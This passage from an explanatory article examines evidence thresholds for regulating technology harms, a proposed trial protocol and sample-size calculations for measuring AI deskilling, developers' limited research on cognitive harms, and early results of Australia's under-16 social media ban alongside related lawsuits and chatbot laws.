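Orben and Matias also propose adjusting how much evidence of harm researchers need before they start testing remedies, an approach they call "minimum viable evidence". Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could set the threshold. It would fall if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests.

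At present, a company that withholds data benefits from the resulting uncertainty. The proposal would change that incentive by making it easier to act against companies that withhold data. Deciding what counts as obstruction would be difficult, because a company may have a good reason to refuse a request, such as protecting its users' privacy.

### Would weaker evidence lead to bad rules?

Mansfield and colleagues give examples of rules made before there was good evidence for them. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., although research suggested the law had no effect. China limits under-18s to three hours of video games a week, and one study suggests this hasn't reduced heavy play. The American Academy of Pediatrics once recommended no screens before age two and at most two hours a day after that. It dropped the rule in 2016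 after a review found too little evidence for specific limits, but the World Health Organization adopted a similar one in 2019.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies based on overstated evidence can be ineffective or do unintended harm, and may reduce public trust in science. Przybylski and another of Mansfield's co-authors were contributing to a research collaboration with Meta, though Meta had no say over their contributions.

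But Orben and Matias want to lower the threshold for testing a remedy, not for imposing it on a whole country. South Korea could have tried its night-time ban in randomly chosen cities for a year. If children there had slept no better than children elsewhere, the government could have dropped the idea with little harm done. Orben is co-leading a similar trial in Bradford, England, that reduces young people's social media use, according to the Science Media Centre (2026).

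The reply works as long as governments treat trial measures as provisional, but a minister under pressure from parents could cite "minimum viable evidence" to justify a permanent law.

The two groups also disagree about the order of research. Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to begin with interviews and observational data, then use the results to design large experiments. Orben and Matias want to test remedies while researchers are still gathering the first evidence. For AI's effect on skill, testing early seems better because researchers already know which outcome to measure, and a trial that changes how an assistant responds to homework questions is cheap and easy to reverse. For companion chatbots, starting with interviews makes more sense because nobody is sure which features do harm.

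### A workable test of AI's effect on ability

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a protocol for testing whether people who check facts with AI become better or worse at checking facts without it. It is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice, but most of it would apply equally well to maths or programming. It has four main steps:

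1. **Baseline.** Everyone does some tasks without AI, so researchers know how good they were at the start.
2. **Practice.** Researchers randomly assign people to one of four groups. One uses an AI that gives the answer first, and another uses an AI that shows evidence and asks for a judgement before giving the answer. A third practises without AI, and a fourth spends the same time on something unrelated.
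3. **Check with and without AI.** The people in the AI groups do new tasks, with the AI available on some of them at random.
4. **Delayed test.** One to two weeks later, everyone does new tasks without AI.

The tasks in the delayed test have to be new because people may remember the old answers. If the test comes right after practice, people who practised without AI may do better only because they have warmed up, as probably happened in Liu's experiments.

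The protocol produces two numbers:

transfer effect = later score after practising with AI − later score after the comparison activity

tool-removal cost = current score with AI − current score without AI

People often mistake the second for a loss of skill. A large tool-removal cost shows only that the AI is useful now.

In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with AI get 70% of the questions right on a later test, as do people who practised without it, while people who didn't practise get 60%. The transfer effect is therefore 0 points compared with ordinary practice and +10 compared with no practice. A good trial needs both comparison groups, because otherwise a company could truthfully advertise only the 10-point gain, or a critic could cite only the lack of gain over ordinary practice.

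Trattner accepts that a test after one or two weeks can't show effects that last for months, and recommends longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly at school or work. A trial of deskilling would have to start with people who already have the skill, let them use AI for six months or a year, and then test them without it. It should also test them again after a few hours of refresher practice, to see whether they were only rusty or had a more serious loss, in which case their old scores would not return.

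The hardest part is keeping the comparison group away from AI for that long, now that billions of people use it. One solution is to randomise topics instead of people. One class could use AI for geometry homework but not for algebra, another could do the reverse, and both would then sit the same exam. This would show whether AI reduces what students learn about a topic, but not whether it weakens their general ability to solve problems.

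### How many people a trial needs

For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

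| Smallest effect to detect (d) | People needed per group | Recruits per group if 20% drop out | Recruits for all four of Trattner's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 | 79 | About 320 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 490 | About 1,960 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,960 | About 7,850 |

Liu's best-controlled experiment analysed 585 people in two groups, fewer than the 780 needed to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably. Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers had 52 participants.

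A good baseline test reduces the number of people a trial needs, because it accounts for differences that existed before the trial. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs only about half as many people, or 200 per group to detect an effect of 0.20.

Other problems increase the number of people a trial needs. If a fifth of the no-AI group secretly uses AI and a fifth of the AI group never does, the gap in AI use between the groups shrinks to 60 percentage points. A true effect of 0.20 then looks like 0.12, and the trial needs about 1,090 people per group. Assigning whole classes to each group also makes the results less precise, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar scores. If each class has 25 students and differences between classes account for 15% of the variation in scores, detecting an effect of 0.20 takes about 1,800 students per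 group.

Trattner argues that no default sample size is defensible, because the number of people a study needs also depends on how many different tasks they do and how much those tasks vary. The sample sizes in the table are therefore minimums, and adding people can't fully make up for a test with only three questions.

A study needs slightly more people to show that AI is harmless than to detect harm. Even if the true effect were zero, researchers would need about 1,700 people per group to rule out an effect of 0.10 in either direction.

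These numbers are large for a university, but a trial with 2,000 people would involve only about one in 600,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Technology companies routinely show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and measure which version people use more. AI companies could use the same method to compare an assistant that gives answers with one that asks users to try first, then invite both groups to take a short test without AI three months later.

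### What AI developers have studied and changed

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 conference papers from 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction and none was about deskilling. Over 2,000 papers that year dealt with AI safety, so these ten make up less than half a per cent of the safety research. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical reports that accompanied seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. The reports regularly covered hate speech and increasingly covered cyberattacks and weapons, but they contained very little about deskilling or addiction.

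Companies appear to concentrate on harms that are covered by law, easy to identify or bad for business. A violent or racist reply is visible in the text, but a loss of skill shows up only in the user, and perhaps not for months.

Keyword counts are a rough measure because a search of titles and abstracts can miss papers that describe the same problem in other words. Chalkidis and Søgaard present their results as general trends, not a complete count. Their search of company documents would also miss research that developers publish elsewhere. OpenAI worked with MIT on the four-week trial of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, Anthropic's research programme produced the trial with programmers, and Microsoft tested an interface that makes people think before the AI writes. Developers have studied these harms, but such studies don't appear to be a routine part of their checks before releasing a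 model.

Developers have also changed their products. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic added learning modes to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

Of these changes, only the learning modes are aimed at skill, and students can switch them off. It is therefore important to know how many students keep them on when homework is due, which a test of the mode itself can't show.

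Google measured learning directly in a 2025 trial with the tutoring company Eedi. The 165 British secondary-school students got help either from a human tutor alone or from a tutor who approved messages drafted by an AI. Students in the AI group were somewhat more likely to solve problems on the next topic (66% against 61%). This is the right kind of outcome to measure, but a tutor supervised every AI message, unlike when a teenager uses a chatbot at home.

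### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. The first official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the ban and about 1,000 of them three months after it began. (The commissioner is Australia's online-safety regulator.)

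The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share of parents who were unaware that their child used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

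A study from the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 teenagers and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). This is consistent with the official figure of 42.1%, because the Newcastle study didn't include 10- and 11-year-olds and counted teenagers who used someone else's account.

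Meta had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s by December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). This count is a poor measure of how many children left the platforms, because only around one million of Australia's about two million children aged 10 to 15 had an account on any restricted platform before the ban. Many must have had several accounts or opened new ones. The government has since raised the maximum penalty for platforms to A$99 million, according to GMJ News' *Australia Tightens Social Media Enforcement With $99 Million Penalties* (2026).

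Most encouragingly, the share of children who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that children without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If many teenagers stay on TikTok mainly because their friends do, these beliefs have to change before leaving becomes easy.

The law took effect for everyone on the same day, so the evaluation has no comparison group of Australian children outside the ban. In the Newcastle study, daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, which may mean the ban prevented a rise among the younger group. Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing teenagers just before and just after their 16th birthday, but this would show only short-term effects. Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* reports that the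 commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, expects the impact to emerge "over generations".

The *Social media age restrictions evaluation* by Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists mental health, online risks, digital habits and family relationships among its outcomes, but not attention or skill. The two-year study will also use school test results, according to *Three months into Australia's world-first social media ban for under-16s*. These could reveal an effect on reading or maths. Adding a five-minute attention test to the remaining surveys would cost little. Britain, France, Spain and other countries preparing similar laws could run such a test before their bans begin.

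### Court cases and chatbot laws

American courts have started to hold social media companies liable for harm to children. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for a girl's addiction and mental health problems and awarded her $6 million, according to Fair Observer's *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (2026). In New Mexico, Meta faces penalties of $942 million in a case about sexual material and contact with predators. In August, 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over addiction, mental health and the use of children's data. Meta and US states reached an $18 billion settlement the same summer.

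Suing over lost attention or skill would be much harder. A plaintiff has to show that a product harmed a particular person, but no one can tell from a student's exam mark whether they would have scored 0.2 standard deviations higher without a chatbot. Lawsuits could still help produce the missing evidence. In *Social media harm abatement*, Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) see successful cases and settlements as an opportunity to set up transparent public health assessments as well as to obtain money.

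Rules on AI chatbots for minors mostly concern privacy, safety and emotional dependence.

| Measure | Main target | Does it address attention or skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Privacy Act, a US Senate bill | Children's data, advertising and features that encourage longer use | Not directly, but it would fund research every year |
| AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill | Companies' liability for harm from chatbots | Only if a court accepted lost skill as harm |
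| California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026 | Suicide risk and long sessions, with reminders to minors to take a break every three hours | No |
| China's interim measures on human-like AI | Mental health and dependence, with time limits and reminders | No, apart from limits on use |
| EU AI Act | Dangerous uses of AI, including hidden manipulation | Only through general duties on AI literacy |

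Chalkidis and Søgaard describe China's measures as the exception to a general neglect of deskilling and addiction, though they say the measures' exact scope is unclear. Time limits address dependence better than loss of skill, because a student can copy an evening's homework from a chatbot in ten minutes, well within any likely limit.

A rule about skill would have to set a standard for what people can do without AI, as simulator tests do for pilots. A hospital that uses AI in colonoscopy could have each doctor do a fixed number of examinations a year without it and track how many growths they find. Schools can base more of a student's grade on supervised exams, which also gives students a reason to do their own homework. Hospitals and schools could make these changes without first proving that AI causes deskilling, and would then have the records needed to find out whether it does.
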